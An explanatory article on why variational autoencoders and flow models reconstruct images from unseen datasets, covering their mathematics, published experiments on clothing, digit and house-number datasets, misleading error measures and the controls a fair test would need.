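# Reconstruction of out-of-distribution images by variational autoencoders and flow models, and what it shows about learning

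## Variational autoencoders, flows and the question put to them

A generative model of images is a neural network that learns a probability distribution from example images and can then produce new images that resemble them. *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced one family of these models, variational autoencoders (VAEs). Another family, flow models, passes an image through a long series of invertible steps. Both turn an image into a list of numbers, called the latent code, and can turn that code back into an image, called the reconstruction.

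*Likelihood Regret* (Xiao, Yan and Amit, 2020) points out that VAEs can often reconstruct images unlike those they trained on. For example, a VAE trained only on pictures of clothing can reconstruct a handwritten digit well. A flow can reconstruct practically any image. Engineers had built anomaly detectors on the expectation that a model would reconstruct images like its training data best and fail on others. It is tempting to take these reconstructions as a sign either that the model learned a great deal or that it failed to learn what distinguishes its training data.

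### Training distributions and the usual datasets

The training distribution is the distribution from which the training images come. For a model of clothing, it can be pictured as an endless supply of product photographs, all processed in the same way, of which the training set is a finite sample. An out-of-distribution (OOD) image comes from some other distribution, in practice nearly always from another dataset. Xiao, Yan and Amit define an OOD image more mathematically, as one with low density under the true training distribution. A handwritten 7 is OOD for a clothing model under both definitions. But nobody can compute the true density, so experiments classify images as OOD by the dataset they come from.

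The datasets' names refer to what the pictures show, but a generative model receives the pixels without the names. In *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) note that semantic content, such as faces or house numbers, typically defines a dataset in computer vision. Semantic features concern the kind of object in the picture, while low-level features are edges, textures and local colour. Two datasets with no object in common may still share many low-level features.

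Five datasets recur in the experiments.

| Dataset | Content | Image size | Colour | Pixel values per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 28×28 | Greyscale | 784 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Clothing, shoes and bags | 28×28 | Greyscale | 784 |
| CIFAR-10 | Animals and vehicles | 32×32 | Colour | 3,072 |
| SVHN | Digits from house numbers | 32×32 | Colour | 3,072 |
| CelebA | Faces of celebrities | 178×218 | Colour | 116,412 |

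MNIST contains 60,000 training digits and 10,000 test digits, handwritten by Census Bureau employees and high-school students (LeCun, Cortes and Burges, *The MNIST Database*). Each digit fits in a 20×20 pixel box inside a 28×28 image, so almost half of every picture is empty margin. Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf (2017) made *Fashion-MNIST* as a direct replacement, with the same image size and training-test split. They took 70,000 product pictures from the online shop Zalando, 7,000 in each of ten categories, shrank them, and inverted the brightness. This made the light backdrop almost black, close to MNIST's background value of zero. The two datasets therefore share a format and a dark background but show different objects.

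CIFAR-10 has ten classes, including airplanes, cats, frogs and trucks. Krizhevsky lists 6,000 images per class, with 50,000 of the total for training. Netzer, Wang and colleagues (2011), in *Reading Digits in Natural Images with Unsupervised Feature Learning*, built the Street View House Numbers dataset (SVHN) by cropping more than 600,000 digits from Google's street photographs. The standard training set has 73,257 digits and the test set has 26,032. The rest are extra examples that are somewhat easier. Netzer and colleagues contrast SVHN with MNIST's clean, isolated characters, since SVHN's fonts, colours and lighting vary widely and many of its digits are blurred. CelebA came out of work on recognising facial attributes by Liu, Luo and colleagues (2014), who published it with more than eight million attribute labels in *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild*. The University of Central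 Florida's page *CelebA* lists 202,599 images of 10,177 people.

Researchers usually train a model on Fashion-MNIST and test it on MNIST, or train it on CIFAR-10 and test it on SVHN. CelebA is used for training in some experiments and for testing in others. Each model accepts only one image format, so images from other datasets may need converting. Xiao, Yan and Amit resized all images to 32×32 pixels. They used only the first channel of colour images for greyscale models, and copied the single channel of grey images three times for colour models. Most of these datasets are more than a decade old but are still in use. *Machine learning development for quantum computing and neutrino physics* (2026) uses MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 as benchmarks.

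### How a variational autoencoder works

A VAE consists of an encoder, a decoder and a prior. The encoder is a network that takes an image $x$ and outputs two numbers for every position in the code, a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$. The model then draws the code at random from the bell curves that these numbers describe:

$$z = \mu + \sigma \odot \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

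Here $\varepsilon$ is fresh random noise and $\odot$ means multiplication position by position. Writing the draw this way keeps the randomness outside the network, so training can adjust $\mu$ and $\sigma$ by gradient descent. The decoder, a second network, takes the code $z$ and outputs a probability distribution over images. The reconstruction comes from this distribution, for example as its mean. The prior $p(z)$ is the model's distribution over codes before it is given an image. Kingma and Welling used a standard Gaussian, in which every code number has mean 0 and variance 1. To generate a new image, one draws a code from the prior and decodes it, without using the encoder.

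Ideally, training would maximise the probability $p(x)$ of each training image. That would require adding up the decoder's contributions over every possible code, which is not feasible. A VAE maximises a lower bound instead, the evidence lower bound or ELBO:

$$\log p(x) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\big[\log p(x|z)\big] \;-\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

Here $q(z|x)$ is the distribution of codes that the encoder produces for $x$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over codes from that distribution. Given a code $z$, the decoder assigns the original image the probability $p(x|z)$. The reconstruction term is the average of $\log p(x|z)$. If the decoder's distribution is a Gaussian of fixed width, this term equals the negative squared difference between the image and its reconstruction, up to a scale factor and a constant.

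The subtracted part is the code cost. It is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another, which is zero only when the two coincide. For Gaussian codes it has a simple form:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j \big(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 1 - \log \sigma_j^2\big)$$

A code number with $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$ incurs no penalty, but it carries no information, because every image would produce the same distribution. A code number with $\mu = 2$ and $\sigma = 0.1$ incurs a penalty of about 3.8 nats, or 5.5 bits. Precise codes far from zero help the decoder but increase the penalty, and training settles on a balance between the two. The objective covers only training images, so whatever a model trained on clothing does with a digit is a side effect.

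The code is usually much smaller than the image. In the networks of Xiao, Yan and Amit, the code has 100 numbers, while a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. For each pixel value, the decoder outputs a probability for each of the 256 possible intensities.

### How a flow works

A flow is a single invertible function $f$ that maps an image $x$ to a code $z$ with as many numbers as the image. Its inverse maps the code back to the image, so a flow has no separate encoder and decoder. The function is a chain of $K$ simpler invertible layers, where $h_k$ is the output of layer $k$, $h_0 = x$ is the image and $h_K = z$ is the code. To generate an image, one draws $z$ from the prior, usually a standard Gaussian, and runs the chain backwards.

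Because nothing disappears on the way, the model can compute the probability density of an image exactly, where a VAE has only a bound. Kingma and Dhariwal (2018), in *Glow*, write the change-of-variables formula as

$$\log p(x) = \log p(z) + \sum_{i=1}^{K} \log \left| \det \frac{d h_i}{d h_{i-1}} \right|$$

$\log p(z)$ is the log-density of the code under the prior, and for a Gaussian it is larger the closer the code is to zero. The fraction $dh_i/dh_{i-1}$ is the Jacobian matrix of layer $i$, which shows how much each output changes when each input changes. The absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which the layer expands a small volume around its input. For example, the one-dimensional flow $z = 2x$ maps an interval of width 0.1 around $x$ to an interval of width 0.2 around $z$. Both intervals hold the same probability, so the density at $x$ is the density at $z$ multiplied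 by the expansion factor, 2.

For a large network the determinant would normally be very expensive to compute. Coupling layers avoid the expense. Such a layer splits its input into two parts, $x_a$ and $x_b$, and leaves $x_b$ alone. A neural network, NN, reads $x_b$ and outputs a scale $s$ (through its logarithm, so that $s$ is always positive) and a shift $t$ for the other part:

$$(\log s,\, t) = \mathrm{NN}(x_b), \qquad y_a = s \odot x_a + t, \qquad y_b = x_b$$

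The inverse is

$$(\log s,\, t) = \mathrm{NN}(y_b), \qquad x_a = (y_a - t)/s, \qquad x_b = y_b$$

Since $y_b$ equals $x_b$, the network receives the same input on the way back and produces the same $s$ and $t$. The network never has to run in reverse, so it can be as complicated as one likes. Suppose $x_a = 5$ and $x_b = 4$, and the network turns 4 into $s = 2$ and $t = -7$. The output is then $y_a = 2 \cdot 5 - 7 = 3$ and $y_b = 4$. Going backwards, the network turns 4 into the same $s$ and $t$, which gives $x_a = (3 + 7)/2 = 5$. The log-determinant is the sum of the logarithms of the scales, here $\log 2$. Kirichenko and colleagues write the same layer with the shift first, as $(x_a + t) \odot \exp(s)$, so their $s$ is the logarithm of the scale.

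One coupling layer changes only part of the image, so a flow must vary which part changes from layer to layer. RealNVP (2016) alternates between splitting the pixels in a checkerboard pattern and splitting the channels, and it also reverses the order of the channels. Glow splits only the channels. Its main addition is an invertible 1×1 convolution, which replaces the fixed reordering. At every pixel position, the model multiplies the vector of $c$ channel values by the same learned $c \times c$ matrix, which starts as a random rotation, and it undoes the step with the inverse matrix. Glow also replaces RealNVP's batch normalisation with a layer called actnorm, which gives each channel its own scale and offset. Each step of Glow applies actnorm, then the 1×1 convolution, then a coupling layer. In comparison runs on CIFAR-10, Kingma and Dhariwal stacked 32 such steps at each of three levels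 of resolution.

Pixel values are whole numbers from 0 to 255, but a flow models a continuous density, which could grow without limit at those isolated values. To prevent this, Kirichenko and colleagues follow the usual practice of adding uniform noise between 0 and 1 to each pixel. The same picture therefore gets a slightly different code each time the flow encodes it.

### What reconstruction means in each model

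To reconstruct an image, a VAE first compresses it into a small, noisy code. The encoder must discard most of the pixel detail, and the decoder must fill the gaps with whatever its training made likely. An accurate reconstruction therefore shows that the code's 100 imprecise numbers were enough for this particular decoder to reproduce the image.

A flow reconstructs an image by running its layers forwards and then inverting them, which recovers the original apart from rounding error in the arithmetic. If noise was added to the input, rounding each pixel value down removes it. Training changes the code that an image receives, but the coupling layers can be inverted with or without training. A reconstruction error near zero therefore only confirms that a flow's software works, whereas for a VAE it is a finding about the model.

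### The measures

Reconstruction error is the distance between an image and its reconstruction, usually the mean squared difference between their pixel values. If a two-pixel image with values 0.5 and 0.2 is reconstructed as 0.4 and 0.2, the error is (0.01 + 0)/2 = 0.005.

The likelihood of an image is the probability, or the probability density, that the model assigns to it. A model that spread its probability evenly over all greyscale pictures of 28×28 pixels would give each of them a likelihood of $256^{-784}$, or $2^{-6272}$. Numbers of that size are awkward, and they depend on the size of the image, so researchers convert them into bits per dimension:

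$$\text{bits per dimension} = \frac{-\log p(x)}{d \,\log 2}$$

where $d$ is the number of pixel values. The even-handed model scores 6,272/784 = 8, which is what storing the raw pixels costs. Lower is better, since an ideal compression program built on the model would need about that many bits for each pixel value. On CIFAR-10, Kingma and Dhariwal report 3.35 bits per dimension for Glow, against 3.49 for RealNVP. At Glow's rate an average image takes some 10,300 bits instead of 24,576. The ELBO of a VAE converts in the same way, but because it is a lower bound on the log-likelihood, the resulting figure is an upper bound on the bits.

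AUROC measures how well a score separates out-of-distribution (OOD) images from familiar ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen OOD image gets a more unusual score than a randomly chosen image from the training distribution. Suppose higher scores are more unusual, two familiar images score 1 and 3, and two OOD images score 2 and 4. The OOD image scores higher in three of the four pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5. When low likelihood is used as the sign that an image is OOD, the AUROC can fall far below 0.5, because models often give OOD images a higher likelihood than the images they were trained on.

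### The question

The VAE trained only on clothing reconstructs a 7 almost exactly. Its training distribution contains no sevens, so a model that had learned only that distribution might be expected to return something closer to a garment. The accurate reconstruction is therefore doubtful evidence that the VAE learned its training distribution well enough to handle unusual inputs.

Havtorn, Frellsen and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical VAEs Know What They Don't Know*, propose another explanation for VAEs with several layers of code, in which the lowest layer learns generic features that can describe a wide range of data. Kirichenko and colleagues argue something similar for flows, finding that the layers exploit correlations between neighbouring pixels. If that is right, the model has learned a generic compression that works on most images because they share these regularities. The clothing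 images used in training would then have mattered mainly as examples of edges and smooth patches.

The reconstruction may also be no evidence of learning. A coupling layer inverts correctly whatever scales and shifts its network produces, even random ones. So does faithful reconstruction of an unseen kind of image show that the model has learned the training distribution, that it compresses images generically, or neither?

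## What the reconstructions of unseen datasets show

The evidence that VAEs reconstruct unfamiliar datasets consists mostly of pictures. Xiao and colleagues trained one VAE on Fashion-MNIST and another on CIFAR-10. They passed MNIST digits through the Fashion-MNIST model and SVHN house numbers through the CIFAR-10 model, and printed each original above its reconstruction. They called the quality of the reconstructions "surprisingly good". In an appendix, they added examples from more datasets and wrote that the CIFAR-10 model reconstructed several of them very well.

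Both networks follow the DCGAN design, whose convolutional layers slide small filters over the image. Four such layers, with 4×4-pixel filters, produce the 100-number code. The clothing model trained for 100 passes through its dataset and the CIFAR-10 model for 200.

Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models*, repeated the demonstration with their own VAEs and added Glow. Their VAEs had a code of 100 numbers for clothing and 200 for CIFAR-10. Their Glow models had two blocks of 16 flow steps for clothing and three blocks of 8 for CIFAR-10. In their captions for both the VAE and Glow, they describe the digits and house numbers as "definite outliers" that the models still reconstruct "in high quality".

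Glow, like any flow, is invertible, so it was certain to reconstruct the unseen images. Cai and Li (2022), in *Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models*, even write that Glow has no reconstruction process, since it produces a likelihood directly. Only the VAE reconstructions can therefore be evidence about learning.

### From the pictures to a conclusion

Xiao and colleagues inferred from the reconstructions that VAEs "model OOD samples very well". Because OOD images also received high likelihoods, they concluded that a VAE does not really treat some images from completely different distributions as OOD. Choi, Yoon and colleagues listed the reconstructions among the phenomena that make OOD detection with generative models difficult.

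The reasoning from the pictures to a claim about learning has three steps:

1. A model that had learned only what clothing looks like could not redraw digits.
2. The clothing VAE redraws digits.
3. So the clothing VAE learned something more general than clothing.

Neither paper tests the assumption about what a clothing-only model could redraw, and it is less certain than it sounds. A VAE's decoder determines which images the model can produce from any code, and the prior determines which of those it tends to generate. Xiao and colleagues also printed random samples from their VAEs and judged from them that the VAEs model their training data well, but a decoder that turns typical codes into clothing can still turn some unusual code into a 7.

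A model can also reconstruct an image well while assigning it a low likelihood. *Negative Sampling in Variational Autoencoders* (2019) trained models on images of clothing, with handwritten letters as negative examples that should receive low likelihoods. Some of the models were also trained to reconstruct the letters. These models could reconstruct MNIST digits, and their likelihoods still separated digits from clothing as well as those of models without this extra training. Letters resemble digits, so the digits were not wholly unfamiliar, but the result shows that good reconstruction does not imply that a model treats an image as in-distribution.

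Three readings of the pictures remain open:

- Generic compression. The edges and smooth patches that the network learned from clothing are enough to describe a digit.
- A property of the architecture. An encoder and decoder of this shape pass most pictures through, and the choice of training images hardly matters.
- An artefact of easy images. A digit is a few strokes on black, so even a poor model gets most of its pixels right.

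The pictures alone are not enough to decide between them. Each paper shows a few examples without explaining how they were chosen, and neither gives a reconstruction error for the unseen datasets. Neither compares the trained VAE with an untrained one, or with a simple method such as principal component analysis (PCA), which approximates every image as a weighted sum of a few fixed patterns.

Xiao and colleagues' detection method, likelihood regret, readjusts the encoder separately for each test image. Most reconstructions looked much the same afterwards, but the digits improved visibly, which suggests that the original digit reconstructions were not perfect. The decoder trained on clothing could therefore produce better digits than it had from the ordinary encoder's codes.

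### Clothing models that fail on digits

Other experiments with the same two datasets gave different results. Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018), in *WAIC, but Why?*, trained a VAE on Fashion-MNIST and found that it reconstructed clothing properly but left MNIST digits "barely recognizable". Yong, Pearce and Brintrup (2021), in *Bayesian Autoencoders*, gave digits to a VAE trained on clothing, and it returned pictures that looked like clothing, as one would expect of a model that had learned only its training distribution.

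Yong and colleagues also quantified the comparison in both directions for both pairs of datasets. They trained VAEs and plain autoencoders, which have an encoder and a decoder but no prior and no noise in the code. The table gives the AUROC for detecting OOD images by their larger squared reconstruction error. Values below 0.5 mean that the unseen images tend to have smaller errors.

| Training dataset | Unseen dataset | Code size | AUROC, VAE | AUROC, plain autoencoder |
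|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 20 | 0.987 | 0.978 |
| MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 20 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 50 | 0.973 | 0.972 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 100 | 0.045 | 0.038 |

In three of the four cases, the models reconstruct the unseen dataset clearly worse than their own. The exception is the model trained on CIFAR-10, which reconstructs a house number more accurately than an animal or vehicle in about 95% of pairings. From these reconstructions, Yong and colleagues suggested that the network had learned to copy its input instead of learning what its training images show. Extra regularisation did not solve the problem. The plain autoencoders behave almost exactly like the VAEs, so the prior and the noise do not produce the pattern.

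The CIFAR-10 result therefore agrees with the published pictures, while the clothing result conflicts with them. Several differences in set-up could explain the conflict. The clothing VAEs of Xiao and colleagues and of Choi, Yoon and colleagues had codes of 100 numbers and trained for 100 passes, compared with 20 of each in the experiment of Yong and colleagues. Choi, Jang and Alemi trained their VAE for only 5,000 steps.

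The weight on the KL term in the training loss may also help explain why only some VAEs trained on clothing can redraw digits. Choi, Jang and Alemi retrained their models with this term multiplied by 0.1, a variant known as a β-VAE with β = 0.1. The lower weight makes training favor faithful reconstruction. They made the change to repair OOD detection, and it worked. The fidelity of a reconstruction therefore depends partly on a setting that the experimenter chooses.

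### Why raw errors mislead

Replacing the pictures with average errors would not be enough, because some datasets are easier than others. Consider a program that ignores its input and always returns an all-black picture. With brightness scaled from 0 to 1, its mean squared error is the average of the squared pixel values, which equals the square of the mean plus the square of the standard deviation. The usual constants for standardising the datasets are a mean of 0.131 and a standard deviation of 0.308 for MNIST, and 0.286 and 0.353 for Fashion-MNIST. This gives

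$$0.131^2 + 0.308^2 \approx 0.11 \quad \text{(MNIST)}, \qquad 0.286^2 + 0.353^2 \approx 0.21 \quad \text{(Fashion-MNIST)}$$

The all-black program appears almost twice as good at digits as at clothing, although it has learned nothing about either. A program that always returns a uniform grey at the dataset's mean brightness does somewhat better, and its error is also lower on digits (0.095) than on clothing (0.125).

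Dividing a model's error by the all-black error removes some of this bias. Suppose a clothing VAE had an error of 0.010 on digits and 0.015 on clothing. By raw error, it reconstructs digits better. But its error is 9% of the all-black error on digits and 7% on clothing, so by this measure it reconstructs clothing better.

The bias also affects how much weight each row of the table deserves. It favors digits, yet the models Yong and colleagues trained on clothing still had larger errors on digits, so that failure is genuine. The 0.999 in the opposite direction is less impressive, since a model that returned blank pictures would also tend to have larger errors on clothing. The CIFAR-10 result is ambiguous because many SVHN digits are blurred, and a blurred picture has little fine detail for a reconstruction to lose. Without a baseline for each dataset, nobody can tell how much of the low error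 on SVHN comes from what the network learned.

Squared error is not the only measure in use, and the choice can reverse the result. Many VAEs for greyscale images score each pixel by binary cross-entropy,

$$-\big[x \log \hat{x} + (1-x)\log(1-\hat{x})\big]$$

where $x$ is the true brightness and $\hat{x}$ the reconstructed one. Yong and colleagues point out that even a perfect reconstruction gets a different score depending on the pixel. A black pixel that comes back black scores 0, the best possible value. A mid-grey pixel ($x = 0.5$) that comes back exactly right scores 0.69. A black pixel that wrongly comes back as dark grey ($\hat{x} = 0.3$) scores 0.36, which is better than the perfect grey. Images with many black pixels therefore look well reconstructed when they are not, and MNIST images are mostly black.

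With cross-entropy, the VAE's AUROC for telling digits from clothing was 0.393, while a VAE trained and scored with squared error reached 0.987. For an ensemble of autoencoders, Yong and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 between the share of black pixels in an image and its score. They also found that, on a single VAE trained on clothing, cross-entropy gave digits and clothing overlapping scores, while squared error and two other measures of image similarity gave the digits worse scores.

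The same flaw probably explains why Choi, Jang and Alemi got numerically similar reconstruction terms for digits and clothing, even though their reconstructed digits were barely recognisable. Their decoder used the distribution that corresponds to binary cross-entropy.

### Code size and direction

If reconstruction works because the code has spare capacity, smaller codes should make it fail. Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018) tested the widest range of code sizes in *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*. They trained each autoencoder on a single MNIST digit class, with ten code sizes from 2 to 798, and treated the other nine classes as OOD. For the model trained on twos, the AUROC of reconstruction error was 0.900 with a code of 4 numbers, 0.738 with 32 and 0.652 with 798. As the code grew, the network reconstructed the other digits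 almost as well as twos.

The trend is uneven. The model trained on zeros peaked at 0.989 with a code of 8, fell to 0.854 at 128 and rose again to 0.954 at 256. The largest codes may also have held less information than their size suggests. If the encoder's pooling layers halve each side of the image, as the matching decoder layers suggest, the encoder reduces the image to 98 numbers before producing the code, so a larger code could not hold more information.

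The training digit mattered as much as the code size. Models trained on ones scored at least 0.998 at every code size, while those trained on eights scored at most 0.778. A one is a single stroke, so nearly every other digit is harder to draw, whereas an eight contains curves that a network could combine into several other digits. Denouden and colleagues trained with cross-entropy, which favours images with more black pixels and may have widened the gap.

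In *Geometric instability of out of distribution data across autoencoder architecture*, Agarwala, Dees and Lowman (2022) trained autoencoders on MNIST with small codes, of 2 to 19 numbers, and gave them images of random pixels. With the smallest codes, the output often looked like an MNIST digit. With larger codes, each network turned the noise images into similar stroke-like shapes, a "generalized character" that differed between networks. So an autoencoder, unlike a flow, does not reproduce every input. However, random noise is an extreme test, because its pixels share no regularities and no code of 19 numbers could describe it.

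Shrinking the code doesn't always prevent unwanted reconstructions either. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (2025) shows that convolutional autoencoders with a two-number code, trained on a few MNIST digits, still reconstruct some artificial anomalies. *Denoising diffusion models for out-of-distribution detection* (2022) shows that the best size depends on the datasets. A deeper autoencoder that builds its codes from a bank of 2,000 stored ones scored 91.5 at telling MNIST from Fashion-MNIST, much better than the standard version. The same change produced the lowest score in the comparison, 89.3, on CIFAR-10 against SVHN.

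A code of 100 numbers is large for small greyscale pictures. *Partially Linear Autoencoders for Manifold Learning and Dimensionality Reduction* (2026) cites estimates that MNIST digits vary in only 7 to 13 independent ways, and cites one network that reconstructed them accurately from 5 numbers. That network was trained on digits, so it could specialise in them. A model trained on clothing must encode a digit using features it learned from clothing, and the extra numbers give it room to do so.

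How well reconstruction error separates two datasets can also depend on which one the model was trained on. *Improving Variational Autoencoder based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Embedded Real-time Applications* (2021) trained a VAE with a 32-dimensional code on KMNIST, a dataset of cursive Japanese characters. The model's squared errors on MNIST digits overlapped with those on KMNIST. When the same network was trained on the digits instead, its errors were clearly larger on the Japanese characters than on the digits. CIFAR-10 and SVHN showed the same asymmetry, but more weakly.

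Models trained on intricate images often seem able to reconstruct simpler ones, but not the other way round. Generic compression would produce this pattern, because a network learns more shapes from varied images. Easy test images would also produce it, because simple pictures have low errors under almost any model. Neither account easily explains why the clothing models failed on digits. Perhaps a network with a code of only 20 numbers uses them all for the broad filled shapes of garments, leaving none for thin strokes.

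### The controls a fair test needs

A convincing experiment would train a model on each dataset in turn and test it on randomly chosen images from both, at several code sizes. It would report the errors relative to a simple guess for each dataset and include comparisons that distinguish between the three interpretations.

The simplest comparison is with an enlarged thumbnail, which involves no learning. A 10×10 greyscale thumbnail takes 100 numbers to store, and an 8×8 colour thumbnail takes 192, which would fit within the 200-number code of Choi, Yoon and colleagues. Enlarging the thumbnail gives a blurred version of the original, whatever the picture shows. A VAE's reconstruction of an unseen dataset is remarkable only to the extent that it is better than the enlarged thumbnail.

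PCA is a somewhat stronger baseline. One would fit 100 patterns to clothing and use them to redraw digits, and it would not be surprising if the results were recognisable. In *A Theory on Flow Matching with Neural Networks* (2026), new images built from just seven PCA patterns were clearly recognisable as digits or garments, although those patterns came from the same dataset as the images. *Partially Linear Autoencoders* shows that nonlinearity helps on familiar images, since autoencoders with a linear decoder had clearly larger errors than fully nonlinear ones at every code size tested on MNIST. If a clothing VAE beat PCA on clothing but not on digits, whatever it had learned beyond PCA's fixed patterns would be specific to clothing.

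One control would be to run the same VAE with random weights. It would almost certainly fail to reconstruct digits because its decoder would never have adapted to its encoder, so the architecture cannot be the whole explanation for a VAE. A more informative control would train the network on artificial images without objects, such as random smooth blobs. If that model reconstructed digits as well as the clothing model did, the clothing model's success would not depend on anything specific to clothing. For comparison, training the same network on MNIST would show how accurately a specialist can reconstruct digits with a code of that size.

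The images need controls as well. *Remedying uncertainty representations in visual inference through Explaining-Away Variational Autoencoders* (2024), a study of how uncertain a VAE's codes are, describes two useful ones. It resized all OOD images and rescaled their brightness to match the training images, so that differences in format or contrast would not be mistaken for differences in content. It also tested copies of the datasets with their pixels shuffled. Shuffling a digit keeps every brightness value, so an all-black guess has exactly the same error on the shuffled digit as on the original. But shuffling also destroys the relations between neighbouring pixels, so a VAE that relies on edges and smooth patches should do much worse on the shuffled digit. The size of that drop would measure how much of the VAE's success on digits came from generic compression.

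## Why an autoencoder can reconstruct images unlike its training data

Training does not penalize an autoencoder for reconstructing unfamiliar images well, so its error on them depends on which other images the final encoder and decoder happen to reproduce. For principal component analysis (PCA), one can calculate this error exactly.

### The linear case

PCA first subtracts the average training image from every image. It then finds the $d$ directions along which the training images vary most and stores them as the columns of a matrix $V_d$. The columns have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, so $V_d^T V_d$ is the identity matrix. If $x$ is an image written as a row of pixel values, the code and the reconstruction are

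$$y = xV_d, \qquad \hat{x} = yV_d^T$$

The reconstruction is the nearest point to $x$ on the flat surface that the $d$ directions span. Suppose an image $a$ already lies on this surface. It is then a weighted sum of the directions, $a = cV_d^T$ for some list of weights $c$, and

$$\hat{a} = aV_dV_d^T = cV_d^TV_dV_d^T = cV_d^T = a$$

The error is zero for any weights, so doubling $c$ doubles the distance from the average image without adding any error. In *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, Bouman and Heskes build on a 1988 proof to show that PCA reconstructs some points perfectly no matter how far they are from every training example.

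When two-dimensional data lie near the origin and close to the diagonal, PCA with one component projects each point onto the diagonal, replacing both coordinates with their average.

| Point | Reconstruction | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| (1.1, 0.9), a training point | (1, 1) | 0.01 |
| (100, 100) | (100, 100) | 0 |
| (1, −1) | (0, 0) | 1 |

PCA's error measures only a point's distance from the diagonal, so the point (100, 100) has a smaller error than the training point even though it is far from all the data. The point (1, −1) is close to the data but has a large error because it lies off the diagonal.

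Adding a component to the code can only lower the reconstruction error on any image or leave it unchanged, because the larger surface contains the smaller one. With two components, the autoencoder in the example above would reconstruct (1, −1) perfectly too. A code can therefore be too large for reconstruction error to separate familiar from unfamiliar images, even though it reconstructs the familiar ones at least as well as a smaller code does.

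If PCA keeps 100 components of 784-pixel clothing images, its reconstructions lie in a 100-dimensional subspace of the 784-dimensional pixel space. An image of pure noise projected onto that subspace would keep on average only 100/784 of its squared length, about 13%. A digit should keep much more if the main directions of variation in clothing are broad patterns of light and dark, because neighbouring pixels in a digit also tend to be similar.

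All of this also holds for an autoencoder whose encoder and decoder are each a single linear layer. At its optimum, the encoder's weights are $V_dC$ and the decoder's are $C^{-1}V_d^T$ for some invertible matrix $C$. Their product is $V_dV_d^T$, the same map as PCA.

### From linear to convolutional autoencoders

Most image autoencoders use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. As long as the same units stay on, such a network is a linear map. Bouman and Heskes give a simple example with training points on the diagonal and a single ReLU in the encoder. A suitable bias keeps the unit on for every training point and also for (100, 100), which is outside the training data. They expect larger networks to behave similarly, because no more units switch on or off beyond the edge of the data.

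Their small networks, trained on a hundred two-dimensional points per cluster, largely confirmed this. One network had lower error in a region well outside the data than across much of the area the data occupied. In the opposite direction, the encoder and decoder no longer matched perfectly, so the PCA argument did not fully carry over. Sigmoid units, which level off for large inputs, stopped the reconstruction at about the ends of a single cluster. With two clusters, they left a band of low error between the clusters.

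Pixel brightness has a maximum, so no image can lie as far out as the point (100, 100). Bouman and Heskes trained a convolutional autoencoder on the MNIST digits 4, 5 and 7, with a code of two numbers. They decoded points across the plane of possible codes into images, passed each image through the whole autoencoder and measured how much it changed, which is its reconstruction error. At one point outside the area of the training codes, they found an image that shared some strokes with the training digits but was not a digit. Its error was 0.014, while the best-reconstructed training image had an error of 8.47. In a second network, trained on 0 and 1, a blend of the two digits had an error of 0.022, against 1.61 for the best-reconstructed training image.

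Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so a mean squared error cannot exceed 1, and these figures are probably sums over the 784 pixels. If so, the training image that the first network reconstructed best had a squared error of about 0.011 per pixel, which is modest.

The comparison also favours the decoded images. With a two-number code, the decoder can produce only images that lie on a curved two-dimensional sheet. A handwritten 4 has wobbles and variations in thickness that two numbers cannot describe, so it lies off this sheet and is never reconstructed exactly. A decoded image is reconstructed closely as long as the encoder returns roughly the code it came from.

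The effect also varied with the random seed and with the digits chosen for training. Regions of low error sometimes vanished after one pass through the data and reappeared after the next. One such region, at the edge of the ones, contained slanted ones, which a user would want the network to reconstruct. Most importantly, Bouman and Heskes searched for their images, whereas nobody designed the MNIST or SVHN test images to suit a particular decoder. Their experiment proves that unfamiliar images with tiny reconstruction errors exist, but it doesn't explain why a network should reconstruct a whole dataset of them well.

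The same gap in the training objective matters outside image research. The CMS Collaboration (2025), in *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection*, looks for unusual sprays of particles at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. It explains that training makes the region of low reconstruction error cover the training data, but no term in the loss stops that region from spreading further. Normalized autoencoders add such a term. The collaboration notes that the problem is well known when the outliers are less complex than the training data, which would fit SVHN digits in a model trained on CIFAR-10.

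### Has the network learned to copy?

A network may reconstruct whole datasets unlike its training data because it copies its input, whatever the input contains. *A Unified Model for Multi-class Anomaly Detection* (You, Cui and colleagues, 2022) called this the "identical shortcut". Its experiments used images of 15 kinds of industrial product, some with defects, and trained networks to reconstruct the features that a pretrained image classifier extracts from each image. As training went on, the reconstruction loss kept falling, but the AUROC for finding defects peaked and then dropped severely because the networks had begun to reconstruct the defects too.

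To explain this, they considered a single layer with as many outputs as inputs, $y = xW + b$. The loss is smallest when $W$ is the identity matrix and $b$ is zero, and a layer with those weights copies any input. A convolutional layer can do the same. An attention layer with learned queries is less prone to copying because it builds its output by comparing each query with the features of the image. To copy an image, its queries would have to match that image, and training has fitted them to defect-free ones. The transformer in their experiment did lose less accuracy than the other networks, and removing its queries cut defect detection by 18.1%.

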